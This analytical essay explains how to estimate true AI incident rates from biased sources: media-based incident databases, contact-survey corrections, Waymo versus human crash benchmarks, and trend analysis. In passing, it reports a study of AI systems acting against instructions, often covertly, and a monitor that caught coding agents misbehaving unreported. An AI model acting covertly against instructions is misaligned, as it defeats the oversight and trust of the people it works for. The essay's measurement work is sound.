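In the pharmacy chatbot example, a minor incident had a 0.25 per cent chance of passing the first four steps, from detection to disclosure, and a severe one had about a 40 per cent chance. About 25 of the 9,900 minor incidents and 40 of the 100 severe ones would become public. An analyst using two databases that both depended on those public accounts could at best estimate a total of 65 incidents, when there were really 10,000.

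Adding other databases would not help much. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both the AIID and AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies, as drawing mainly on news and trade media. MIT's tracker can't serve as a second list because, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes, it adds new labels to the AIID's records. The two would overlap almost completely, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that almost no incidents were missing.

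There seems to be no published estimate of how many incidents the AIID and AIM share. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) came close to having the data for one. It combined 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM to study how organisations respond to AI failures. It did not remove incidents that appeared in more than one database, so its total of 9,705 entries is not a count of distinct incidents.

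Their figures show how much the overlap estimate depends on the missing count of AIID incidents that are also in AIM. The estimate would be 7,027 if AIM had all 1,200 AIID incidents, about 14,000 if it had half of them, and about 70,000 if it had a tenth.

The self-harm cases from 2025 show the same problem on a small scale. Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AIID and three in AIM, but don't say how many appeared in both. The estimated total would be six if all three AIM cases were also in the AIID, nine if two were, and 18 if only one was. A difference of one match can therefore double or halve the estimate, and none of these totals accounts for cases that no journalist heard of.

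Popchanovska and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could measure the overlap fairly easily by picking 200 AIID incidents at random and looking for each one among the AIM entries. If 80 turned up, AIM's share would be 40 per cent, plus or minus about seven percentage points. Dividing 7,027 by this share would give an estimate of about 17,600 incidents in the news, with a range of roughly 15,000 to 21,000.

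Before doing this, the researcher would have to remove AIM's duplicates, which would otherwise inflate the estimate, and decide when two entries describe the same incident. One database may record a deepfake scam as a single incident while the other has an entry for each victim. Different formats can also make matching harder. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that even the AIID and AIAAIC, which have similar procedures for accepting reports, organise their data differently. If the researcher missed half of the true matches, the estimate would double. Mistakes in matching could therefore offset the bias from shared news sources, so the total could seem plausible despite both errors.

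The databases' editors could still use the result to estimate roughly how many incidents in the news they had missed. Estimating how many incidents never reach the news would require a second list from a different source, such as hospital records or a company's complaint records. Even those might over-represent severe cases, since a patient in intensive care is more likely than one with an upset stomach to appear in both a hospital's files and a newspaper.

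## Can a fuller count of one group correct the rest?

If hospitals kept a full log of AI incidents and schools kept none, an analyst could work out what share of hospital incidents go unreported and assume the same share for schools. Fournet and Barrat tested this kind of correction on contact networks in 2017. They took complete sensor data, used their model of incomplete reporting to remove people and short contacts, and tried to rebuild the network from what remained. They aimed to produce **surrogate data**, an artificial network in which simulated epidemics would grow as large as in the real one, rather than to recover the actual missing contacts.

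### Two ways to rebuild a network

The simpler method fills in the missing people and assumes that they mixed as the sampled people appear to have done:

1. Calculate the density of the incomplete network.
2. Add the missing people to each class, and work out how many links the full population would have at the same density.
3. Add those links one at a time. For each, pick a person at random, choose a class for the other end according to the mixing pattern in the incomplete data, and pick someone in that class whom the first person has not yet met.
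4. Give each link a duration drawn at random from those the sensors recorded.

In one test on the Marseille school, the model left 405 links among 135 students, or 4.5 per cent of the 9,045 possible pairs. All 327 students form 53,301 possible pairs, and the same share of those is about 2,386 links, but the real network had 5,818. Filling in makes up for students who did not take part, but not for contacts that respondents left out, because those omissions had already lowered the density.

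The other method, rescaling, also uses the true density of one class, which researchers could measure by having that class wear sensors. They divide this density by the class's density in the incomplete data and multiply the density of the whole network by the result. They then add people and links as before. Rescaling produced 4,705 links, 81 per cent of the true number.

Fournet and Barrat ran the same test on 217 people in the offices of France's public health surveillance institute, where departments mixed much more than the school's classes did. The table includes approximate numbers of links within and between groups, calculated from the percentages they report.

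| | School | Office |
|---|---|---|
| True links | 5,818 | 4,274 |
| Links left in the sample | 405 | 348 |
| Links after filling in | 2,386 | about 1,900 |
| Links after rescaling | 4,705 | 3,048 |
| Within groups: true, then rescaled | 4,010, then 3,910 | 1,800, then 1,770 |
| Between groups: true, then rescaled | 1,800, then 800 | 2,480, then 1,280 |

Rescaling recovered nearly all the links within groups but only about half of those between them. Classmates spend longer together than students from different classes do, so they report a larger share of their contacts with each other. A factor measured inside one class is too small for contacts between classes, but Fournet and Barrat assumed that under-reporting affects every part of the network equally. A larger share of the office's links were between groups, so its estimated total was further below the true one.

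Rescaling still produced much more realistic simulated epidemics than filling in did. Their average size was close to correct at the school, while filling in gave epidemics that were clearly too small at realistic levels of under-reporting. Rescaling also worked on the real friendship survey, turning 413 reported friendships into a network of 5,376 links.

However, the largest epidemics were too big, slightly at the school and badly at the office. Fournet and Barrat attribute this to the random durations, which make a brief chat between departments as likely to be assigned an hour as a meeting between close colleagues. Contacts between departments made up 24 per cent of contact time in the real office but 42 per cent in the rebuilt network. An infection could therefore spread through the whole building too easily, even though the network had too few links.

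### When filling in was enough

Mastrandrea and Barrat had more success with filling in when they applied it to the real Marseille diaries. They started with 108 students in six classes and added the 96 classmates who had worn sensors but lacked usable diaries. The diaries showed no links between some pairs of classes, which would have trapped a simulated infection, so the researchers replaced those zeros with random values from the range seen between other classes. They also replaced the students' overstated durations with durations from sensors.

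The rebuilt network had 1,324 links, compared with 1,600 in the sensor data, and its epidemics were about the right size. Results were nearly as good with durations from a curve fitted to five public data sets from two primary schools, an office, a hospital and a conference. A researcher with only diaries could therefore have done the same. With the durations the students reported, the epidemics were far too large.

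Fournet and Barrat explain this success by the density of the diary network, which was close to that of the sensor network, at about 0.05 for the whole school. The match was partly luck, because the students who kept diaries came mostly from a few classes, which raised the density by roughly as much as their omissions lowered it. Within the six classes, the density was 0.05 for the diaries and 0.08 for the sensors.

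An epidemic can reach a realistic size in a network that lacks a sixth of its links, especially if random durations have the opposite effect on its size. For AI incidents, the analyst usually wants to know the total itself, so an error in it can't be offset this way.

### Applying one sector's factor to another

Suppose hospitals logged 500 AI incidents last year, and 25 of them reached a public database. Each report then stands for 20 incidents. Schools keep no log, but the database has 40 reports of incidents in schools. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 800.

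If only 0.5 per cent of school incidents reach the database, compared with 5 per cent of hospital incidents, the true number of school incidents is 8,000. The calculation gives too low a number because it assumes the same average detection probability in both sectors. Allowing for chance in both sets of reports gives a range of roughly 500 to 1,300, which is still far below 8,000.

The estimate can also be wrong if the two groups have different mixes of minor and severe incidents. Suppose the hospitals had 450 minor incidents, of which 2 per cent (9) were reported, and 50 severe ones, of which 32 per cent (16) were. If the schools reported 24 minor and 16 severe incidents, then at the same reporting rates they had 1,200 minor incidents and 50 severe ones. That makes 1,250 in total, whereas applying the hospitals' overall reporting rate of 5 per cent to the schools' 40 reports gives only 800.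 An analyst can avoid this error by calculating a separate correction factor for each level of severity, if the hospitals' logs record how severe each incident was.

Using a separate correction factor for each severity level would not help if schools report a smaller share of their incidents at every level than the fully counted group does. That seems likely, because an organisation careful enough to log every incident probably also reports more of them, so its factor would be too small for everyone else.

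The contact studies show how large this error can be. The Marseille students' reporting rate implies a correction factor of 3.2. Multiplying the American high school's reports by that factor would have recovered only about 11 per cent of the contacts there.

The best check is to log incidents in a second sector as fully as in the first, then see whether the first sector's correction factor predicts the second's total. Fournet and Barrat could see where rescaling failed only because they had sensor data for every group.

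### Car crashes that the police never hear about

Road safety researchers already make corrections like these when they compare driverless cars with human drivers. Until mid-2025, US rules required companies to report almost any driverless-car collision that caused damage or injury, however slight. Most figures for human drivers come from police records, which leave out many minor crashes. An uncorrected comparison therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are.

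The US road safety regulator estimates how many crashes the police miss. Its report, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), estimates that crashes in 2019, including those that nobody reported, injured 4.5 million people and damaged 23 million vehicles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), who all worked for Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, turned the regulator's estimates into correction factors in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*.

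| Worst outcome of the crash | Share the police miss | Crashes per police report |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 59.7% | 2.48 |
| Non-fatal injury | 31.9% | 1.47 |
| Death | 0% (assumed) | 1.00 |

These figures give a detection curve with three points, at 0.40, 0.68 and 1. On American streets other than interstates, human drivers had 4.10 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022. Correcting for unreported crashes raises this rate to 8.94. For crashes with an injury, the correction raises the rate less, from 1.21 to 1.76.

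(These rates count vehicles, so a collision between two cars counts once for each driver. Scanlon and colleagues found that several earlier studies had counted it only once for human drivers, which makes their crash rate 44 per cent too low.)

The factor for minor crashes is very uncertain. The regulator's estimate relies partly on a telephone survey, which has the same weakness as a contact diary, since people forget small scrapes. A study that fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors suggests that police reports miss 84 per cent of property-damage crashes, so each report stands for 6.25 crashes instead of 2.48. With that factor, the national rate is 19.8 crashes per million miles. Even with the cameras and sensors, the researchers had to ask drivers whether anyone had called the police.

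A third study recorded human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco over 5.6 million miles and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles. General Motors and its driverless-car company Cruise supported the study, and Cruise used the estimate as a benchmark for its own cars. Scanlon and colleagues' corrected rates for the city are only 10.5 and 17.6 crashes per million miles. They could not tell whether their corrections were too small or the ride-hail study had counted more minor collisions.

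San Francisco also shows how a national factor can fail when applied to one city. California does not require its police forces to send the state records of crashes without injuries, and some forces send few or none. These crashes make up about a third of San Francisco's crashes in the state data, compared with 71 per cent nationally. If the city's police are among those that don't send all these records, a factor that corrects for crashes drivers fail to report won't make up for the missing records.

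### Four results from the same Waymo crashes

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor driverless crashes instead of adding unreported human ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, paid for the study. The researchers read each company's account of its crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

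Their data contain 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers judged 64 of these to be definitely or possibly worth reporting. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas.

Without correction, the result of the comparison is reversed. The table also shows the results of multiplying Teoh and colleagues' human crashes by Scanlon and colleagues' two sets of factors.

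| Correction | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 4.1 | 83% higher |
| Add unreported human crashes, using the regulator's estimate | 7.4 | about 8.4 | about 12% lower |
| Add unreported human crashes, using the study with cameras | 7.4 | about 18 | about 58% lower |
| Remove minor Waymo crashes | 1.3 | 4.1 | 68% lower |

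The 12 per cent figure is probably too unfavourable to Waymo, because it compares scrapes that Waymo had to report with crashes that human drivers recalled over the phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that adding unreported human crashes works only if they resemble the minor crashes in the driverless data.

The last two rows are closer together, partly because they treat minor crashes similarly. Teoh and colleagues judged 16 per cent of driverless crashes without injuries to be worth reporting, and the camera study implies that human drivers report 16 per cent of theirs. The match may be a coincidence, since the camera study left out damage below about $1,500. Making both corrections at once would adjust for the same difference in reporting twice.

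Judging written accounts is subjective, and there are signs that the researchers removed too many crashes. Across all companies, the police were involved in about 92 (16 per cent) of the driverless crashes that the researchers judged not worth reporting, slightly more than the roughly 88 police-involved crashes they kept. Some officers may have come only because a driverless car was blocking the road, though.

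Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, repeated the exercise with a language model, which classified 26.8 per cent of crashes as reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6 per cent. Of the 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, the model wrongly classified 20 as ones where nobody would have called the police, because the company's account did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that mistake by checking a separate field in the data.

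Errors of this size would not change the overall result. If Waymo's share rose in the same proportion as in Jang's test, about 79 crashes would be reportable instead of 64, and Waymo's rate would still be 61 per cent lower than the human rate. To match the human rate, 203 of the 372 crashes would have to be reportable.

The choice of comparison area can matter as much as the correction. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with human drivers across a wider urban area that includes Oakland. The human rate there was 2.40, and Waymo's was 35 per cent lower. Scanlon and colleagues' uncorrected human rate for San Francisco County alone was 5.86 in 2022, and Waymo's rate would be 73 per cent lower than that.

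Waymo's researchers have reached similar conclusions. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that they corrected for under-reporting and found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. If they used the regulator's factor of about 1.47 for injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 71 per cent without the correction. In 2025 they extended the work to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

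The agreement between the insurers' institute and the company is reassuring, but their studies are not fully independent. Both rely on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. Researchers from both organisations also worked together on the *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and Kidd, 2025), which recommends that such studies address differences in crash reporting.

### Comparisons that need less correction

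Scanlon and colleagues recommend comparing severe crashes where possible, because the police hear about most of them. But severe crashes are rare, so the comparison requires many more miles of driving. If a driverless car crashed half as often as human drivers, researchers would need about 1.3 million miles for a good chance of detecting the difference using crashes of every severity, 240 million using serious-injury crashes, and 1.45 billion using fatal crashes. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026.

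Severe crashes may also be less well recorded than they seem. The regulator estimates that the police miss only 6 per cent of seriously injured people. But when San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records, it found no police report for 39 per cent of severely injured vehicle occupants. The department counted anyone who went to a trauma centre as severely injured, which explains at least some of the difference.

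Injuries also depend on how many people are in the car, and about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. In Jang's comparison of crash types, 28 per cent of 167 driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 per cent. Towing is no better a measure of severity, because companies often tow a car that can't drive itself even when the damage is slight.

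Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, because other people decide whether to claim against a driver or a driverless-car company. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, rates 88 and 92 per cent lower, respectively, than for human drivers in the same areas. People may be quicker to claim against a large company than against another driver, but that would raise Waymo's claim rate, so it can't explain why the rate was lower.

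## Does a rising number of reports mean that incidents are rising?

The AIID recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) presents these figures under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the rise to wider use of AI. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, says in Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

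All three explanations could be true at once. Comparing two years could still be safer than estimating a total if the database misses the same share of incidents each year. If it misses 98 per cent every year, for example, its count should rise by half whenever incidents rise by half.

### When a constant bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument. They say that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods, "assuming a fixed measurement protocol". To see why, write the identity from the first section for each year and divide one by the other:

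*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*E*₂ / *E*₁) × (λ₂ / λ₁) × (π̄₂ / π̄₁)

If the average detection probability π̄ is the same in both years, the last factor is 1. Reports then grow as fast as incidents, on average, however small π̄ is. Dividing the growth in reports by the growth in exposure gives the change in the true incident rate.

But π̄ depends on both the detection curve and the mix of severities, so it stays constant only if neither changes or their changes offset each other. A change in the mix can mislead an analyst comparing two years, just as a difference in mix can mislead one comparing two companies. If the earlier example's 10,000 minor, 1,000 moderate and 100 severe incidents became 5,000, 1,000 and 200 a year later, incidents would fall by 44 per cent, but expected reports would rise by half, from 70 to 105. Comparing one severity level at a time again avoids this problem.

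A shift of this kind may be under way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, argues that AI is failing less often per use, but its worst failures are becoming more serious. Its examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to the wrongful death lawsuits of 2025 and 2026.

The detection curve can also change. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 incidents in one year and 2 per cent of them reach a database, so it receives 20 reports. The next year, use triples and incidents per use fall by 43 per cent, so there are 1,710 incidents.

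| Detection in the second year | Expected reports | Change in reports | Change in reports per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | down 15% | down 72% |
| 2% | 34 | up 71% | down 43% |
| 4% | 68 | up 242% | up 14% |

Only the middle row gives the right answers. If detection halves, reports fall even though incidents rise by 710. If detection doubles, even an analyst who divides reports by use will conclude that the chatbot has become more dangerous, when it has become 43 per cent safer.

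Small counts can also differ by chance. If the expected number of reports were the same in both years, a gap as large as the one between 20 and 34 would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The AIID's rise from 233 to 362 is much too large to be due to chance, as long as most incidents are reported independently.

### What changes the chance of detection

Media attention can quickly raise the share of incidents that get reported. After a few stories about chatbots and delusions appear, reporters look for more, and families recognise what happened to a relative. The share can also fall as incidents become familiar, since a newspaper that covered the first lawyer to cite AI-invented cases may ignore the hundredth. Trout and colleagues expect both effects in the AI Incident Database's figures, but suspect that growing under-reporting "heavily dominates".

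New monitoring can raise the number of recorded incidents even if incidents are no more common. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents found misbehaviour that employees had not reported, so a count already under way would have jumped when the monitor was introduced. A company can produce a similar jump by searching its old records for incidents.

Databases also change how they collect reports. The OECD has used language models to classify news events for AIM since November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries. Until the relabelling is complete, any difference between counts from before and after that date will partly reflect the change of method.

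When editors search old news for incidents, as Atherton did for Kosovo, counting incidents by the date they entered the database produces a false surge in the year of the search. Counting them by the date they happened instead raises the totals for earlier years, which could hide a real increase since then.

Reporting delays can create a false decline at the end of a series. Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021, compared with the 170-day average for driverless cars, so counts for recent months will be too low, especially for cars. They correct for this by estimating how many reports are still to come. For example, if 60 per cent of incidents usually reach the database within three months, the analyst divides the count of incidents from three months ago by 0.6. The correction fails if editors become faster or slower.

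### A test with driverless cars

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check whether the AIID's monthly count of driverless-car incidents rises and falls with the real number. They compared the two series from January 2019 to February 2025, when the AIID recorded at most four incidents a month and the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

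The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for a delay of up to six months raised it to 0.20 at most. An algorithm for finding the dates when each series moved to a new level found five in the state's data, and only two of them also appeared in the AIID's.

The low correlation is weaker evidence of changing detection than it seems. More than half of the months had no AIID incidents at all, and with so few events, chance would keep the correlation low even if detection never changed. Some of the AIID's incidents also happened outside California. Yearly totals would have been a fairer test, but there are too few years to learn much from them. The result does show that the AIID's monthly figures can't be used to judge whether driverless cars are getting safer.

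California's records of miles driven also allow a rate to be calculated. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID's monthly count hardly changed, while the number of incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents are due to more driving, not worsening safety. But if the rate had been constant, chance would have produced a trend at least that strong 27 per cent of the time. The measured rate could also have declined because journalists were losing interest in minor crashes.

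### Separating harm from media attention

Deepfakes have no official count to compare with, so Abraham and colleagues tried to remove the effect of attention statistically. They adjusted monthly counts of 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 for Google searches for "deepfake". They used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a stand-in for use. The raw count surged in 2023, but the adjusted count had already risen to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months.

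The adjustment may remove too much. People search for deepfakes partly because deepfakes have harmed someone, so treating searches only as a measure of public attention can hide a real increase in harm. GitHub bookmarks are also a weak measure of use, because a programmer who bookmarks a tool may never make a deepfake, and a criminal may make thousands with one copy.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected posts on X in which users shared evidence of AI systems acting against instructions, often covertly. Over about five months, the monthly number of reported incidents grew almost fivefold, while the number of posts discussing the subject less than doubled. Growing attention alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, but rapid growth in the use of AI agents could account for much of the rest.

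In a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents AIM found in the news was rising but that their share of all detected AI-related events was stable. Dividing by all detected events cancels any change in coverage that affects every AI story equally. The share doesn't measure harm per use, however, because the number of AI stories is a poor guide to how much people use AI. If use has grown faster than AI news, the rate of harm per use could be falling even though the share is stable.

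The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of media coverage over time. Some shares increase, some decline, and others rise and fall intermittently.

A theme's share of reported incidents can fall while its count rises. If the total doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while a theme's share drops from 10 to 6 per cent, that theme has grown from 100 reported incidents to 120. Even if the count falls, the only change may be that journalists are covering other topics.

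Totals can also hide opposite trends. According to Booth, AIID reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of people using AI maliciously had grown eightfold since 2022. A single growth rate for "AI incidents" would describe none of these categories well, and there is no reason to think detection changed equally for all of them.

### Estimating trends in harm and use

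Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't depend on database counts alone. The analyst first defines the question precisely, then estimates both harm and exposure in each of two periods. The best source is a direct measurement, such as official crash reports. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are lacking too, asks experts for a plausible range. The two trends then determine one of four labels:

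| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Use falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

A question is labelled "Unclassifiable" if the evidence is too poor or the trend is too close to flat. The researchers gave cyberattacks and deepfake scams this label because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported. The labels describe only the direction of change, so total harm can still grow under "Mitigating" if use grows fast enough.

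That is their verdict on chatbots and self-harm in the US. They estimate that conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, a threefold increase. Conversations with a harmful response rose about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to the 4 million discussed earlier. Harm per conversation therefore fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.57 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but draws the right conclusion.)

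The researchers allowed for uncertainty by running a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by a factor of about 1.5. The simulation gave 58.6 per cent of the weight to "Mitigating", 31.6 per cent to "Unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent to "Escalating".

In this example, a constant bias cancels when the two years are compared. Dividing harm by conversations gives the share of conversations with a bad response, which was 60 per cent in 2024 and averaged 33 per cent in 2025. This largely removes errors in the number of users. If OpenAI's tests made every model look ten times worse than it is in ordinary use, the true shares would be 6 and 3.3 per cent, but the ratio between them would be the same.

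The conclusion therefore depends on whether the tests exaggerate equally for old and new models. If OpenAI picked test conversations that older models had handled badly, the tests would overstate the newer models' improvement. The researchers also had no figures for models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and assumed the same 60 per cent for the whole year.

Comparing whole years also hides a fall in late 2025. By the same estimates, harmful responses averaged about 200,000 a month in 2024 and 460,000 a month from January to July 2025, then fell to about 120,000 a month from October, below the 2024 average. The total for 2025 was still higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows a spike followed by a fall as a steady change.

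The databases suggest a different trend. Matching AIID entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, and matching AIM entries rose from eight to 77. Dividing the AIID's sixfold rise by the threefold rise in conversations implies that harm per conversation doubled, whereas the researchers estimate that it nearly halved. Counting only the AIID's individual cases, which rose from two to six, implies no change. With so few cases, chance could explain much of the difference, and deaths may not follow the same trend as bad responses. But greater press interest after the first lawsuits would also have made database entries rise faster than harm.

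### Is AI causing fewer incidents per use?

Trout and colleagues tried to answer this question for generative AI as a whole. They built an incident index from AIID entries, lawsuits, and the enforcement figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as the numbers of banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. Their usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on AI models.

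From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.77-fold and the usage index 19.26-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell to 19.6 per cent of their 2023 level. When the researchers left out one source at a time, that figure ranged from 11.2 to 30.9 per cent. Incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of the 45 combinations they tried with one or two sources left out.

That test shows whether the result depends on a particular source. It can't reveal a fall in detection that affects all the sources at once, and the growing under-reporting that the researchers suspect would make the decline look too steep. To see how much this could matter, divide 19.6 per cent by the change in detection:

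| Average detection in 2025, compared with 2023 | Incidents per use in 2025, compared with 2023 |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 10% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half | 39% |
| A quarter | 78% |
| A fifth | 98% |

Detection would have to fall about fivefold in two years to cancel the decline. In the least favourable combination with one source missing, a threefold fall would nearly cancel it. If detection halved, a clear decline would remain in all of these versions.

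A fivefold fall in people's willingness to report or sue over the same kind of harm seems unlikely, given how much attention AI received in those years. But the share of incidents that are detected also falls when the mix of incidents becomes milder. If most of the new use is quick questions and automatic search summaries, most of the new incidents may be small errors that nobody would report. The number of errors per use could then stay the same while the index fell.

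The choice of data matters at least as much. Companies' spending on AI models grew 25-fold while AIID incidents roughly doubled, so incidents per dollar spent appear to have fallen even more steeply, by 91 per cent. The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller decline. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5 per cent. If the share of misuse that OpenAI detected fell by one-eighth, there was no true decline. If OpenAI became better at catching misuse, the true decline was larger. OpenAI's figures also include harm that it prevented.

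Several sources have no data for 2023, the base year for both indices, and this seems to affect the results. Removing one of four sources can raise a simple average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03. But the researchers report 5.94 without the AIID, so the way they handled the missing years must also be influencing the index.

The claim that incidents per use fell is still easier to defend than the claim that total incidents rose. The AIID's count grew 2.4-fold from 2023 to 2025, so if the average detection rate also grew 2.4-fold, the number of incidents covered by its definition did not rise. An increase in detection of that size is much easier to imagine than the fivefold fall in detection that would mean incidents per use had not fallen.

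## Where does the comparison with contact surveys fail for media and user reports?

In a contact study, researchers ask a known group of people to list everyone they met that day, but nobody asks journalists or chatbot users to list every AI failure they know of. Journalists write about what will interest their readers, users post what surprised or annoyed them, and editors add the cases they come across. This difference affects some of the contact model's assumptions more than others.

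### News selects for more than severity

Severity is only one of many things that affect whether the press covers an AI incident. *From Incidents to Insights*, which analysed 962 AIID incidents, points out that the media favour surprising or controversial events. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that news stories tend to be new, emotional or about a particular person.

A trivial incident can therefore enter a database more easily than a serious one. AIAAIC lists an episode in which ChatGPT answered people in gibberish. If a benefits office's software wrongly stopped payments to a few hundred families every year, reporters might cover it the first time but probably not the fifth.

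A company's fame also affects which incidents get reported. Sixteen large technology companies and services, such as Google, Tesla and TikTok, developed or deployed the AI in 35 per cent of the AIID incidents, though heavy use of their products could explain much of that share. The effect of who the victim is can be separated more easily from the effect of heavy use. Among Tesla crashes, those in which the car hit an emergency vehicle caused more controversy, and journalists were more willing to blame the company instead of the driver.

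Journalists' interests also change. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a paper by three business students, used software to group the AIID's reports by topic. Reports of robot accidents were prominent from 2015 to 2018, then declined as reporters turned to subjects such as predictive policing. Generative AI became the dominant topic after ChatGPT's release. The students suspect that journalists lost interest in robots, although the reports alone can't rule out a fall in robot accidents. They attribute a dip in 2022 to how the database collected its data.

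*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared AI news from six regions. Overall, the coverage emphasised risks to society and to legal rights over other risks, and an outlet's political leaning may influence which risks it covers. Two equally severe harms could therefore have very different chances of reaching a database.

Location makes a large difference. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* counted 905 AIAAIC incidents in May 2024, and the table shows the five countries with the most.

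| Country | Incidents | Share of all 905 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% |
| China | 53 | 5.9% |
| India | 21 | 2.3% |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% |

India has about 21 times as many people as the UK, so the UK has roughly 60 times as many entries per person. Lower AI use in India could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The AIID has a similar slant, with sources almost exclusively in English. In 2024, the Guardian supplied more of its reports than any other outlet.

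Even after a story appears in the press, its chance of entering the AIID depends on a few people's time and interests. Seven of the 962 incidents involve ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire by sound. That count may reflect the editors' interests more than how often the system causes incidents, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports about police use of AI.

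One prolific contributor who spoke to the researchers said they stop looking for articles about an incident when new ones no longer add anything interesting or when they run out of time. The number of articles per incident ranges from one to 58, and *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the database, describes incidents with more reports as typically more damaging or sensational. If the number of articles also depends on when a contributor stops looking, it is a poor measure of either severity or media attention.

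### Harm without an event

Contact surveys can miss a two-minute chat that everybody forgets, but the chat is still an event that a sensor can record. Some AI harms involve no such event, so even a perfect log would not contain one.

Suppose a hiring tool lowers women's chance of an interview from 10 to 9 per cent. Out of 100,000 women who apply, about 1,000 miss an interview because of the tool, but none of them can know that she is one of the 1,000. The employer's records don't identify them either, because they show only 91,000 rejections. Comparing women with equally qualified men could reveal the harm, but extra reporting by individuals could not, because the probability of detecting any single case is zero.

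Paeth and colleagues describe an AIID entry for a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether this harmed any particular viewer, though it may have harmed public debate. The AIID's editors include such cases but find them among the hardest to analyse and to compare with other incidents.

Other harms build up gradually. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, which AIAAIC also requires to be sudden. An artist might complain when a company copies a painting to train a model, but a slow fall in illustrators' rates involves no single event that would prompt a report.

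*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, shows which harms appear when researchers start from such databases. The most common specific type of harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, many of them likely to shock readers and interest the police. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. The researchers' list of possible harms also included desensitisation and the erosion of trust in public information, but they assigned no incidents to either.

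Those zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers gave each incident only one code for harm to the child and one for harm to society. They might have coded a case that involved desensitisation under a more obvious harm. The researchers warn against concluding that sexualisation outweighs dependence or subtle persuasion.

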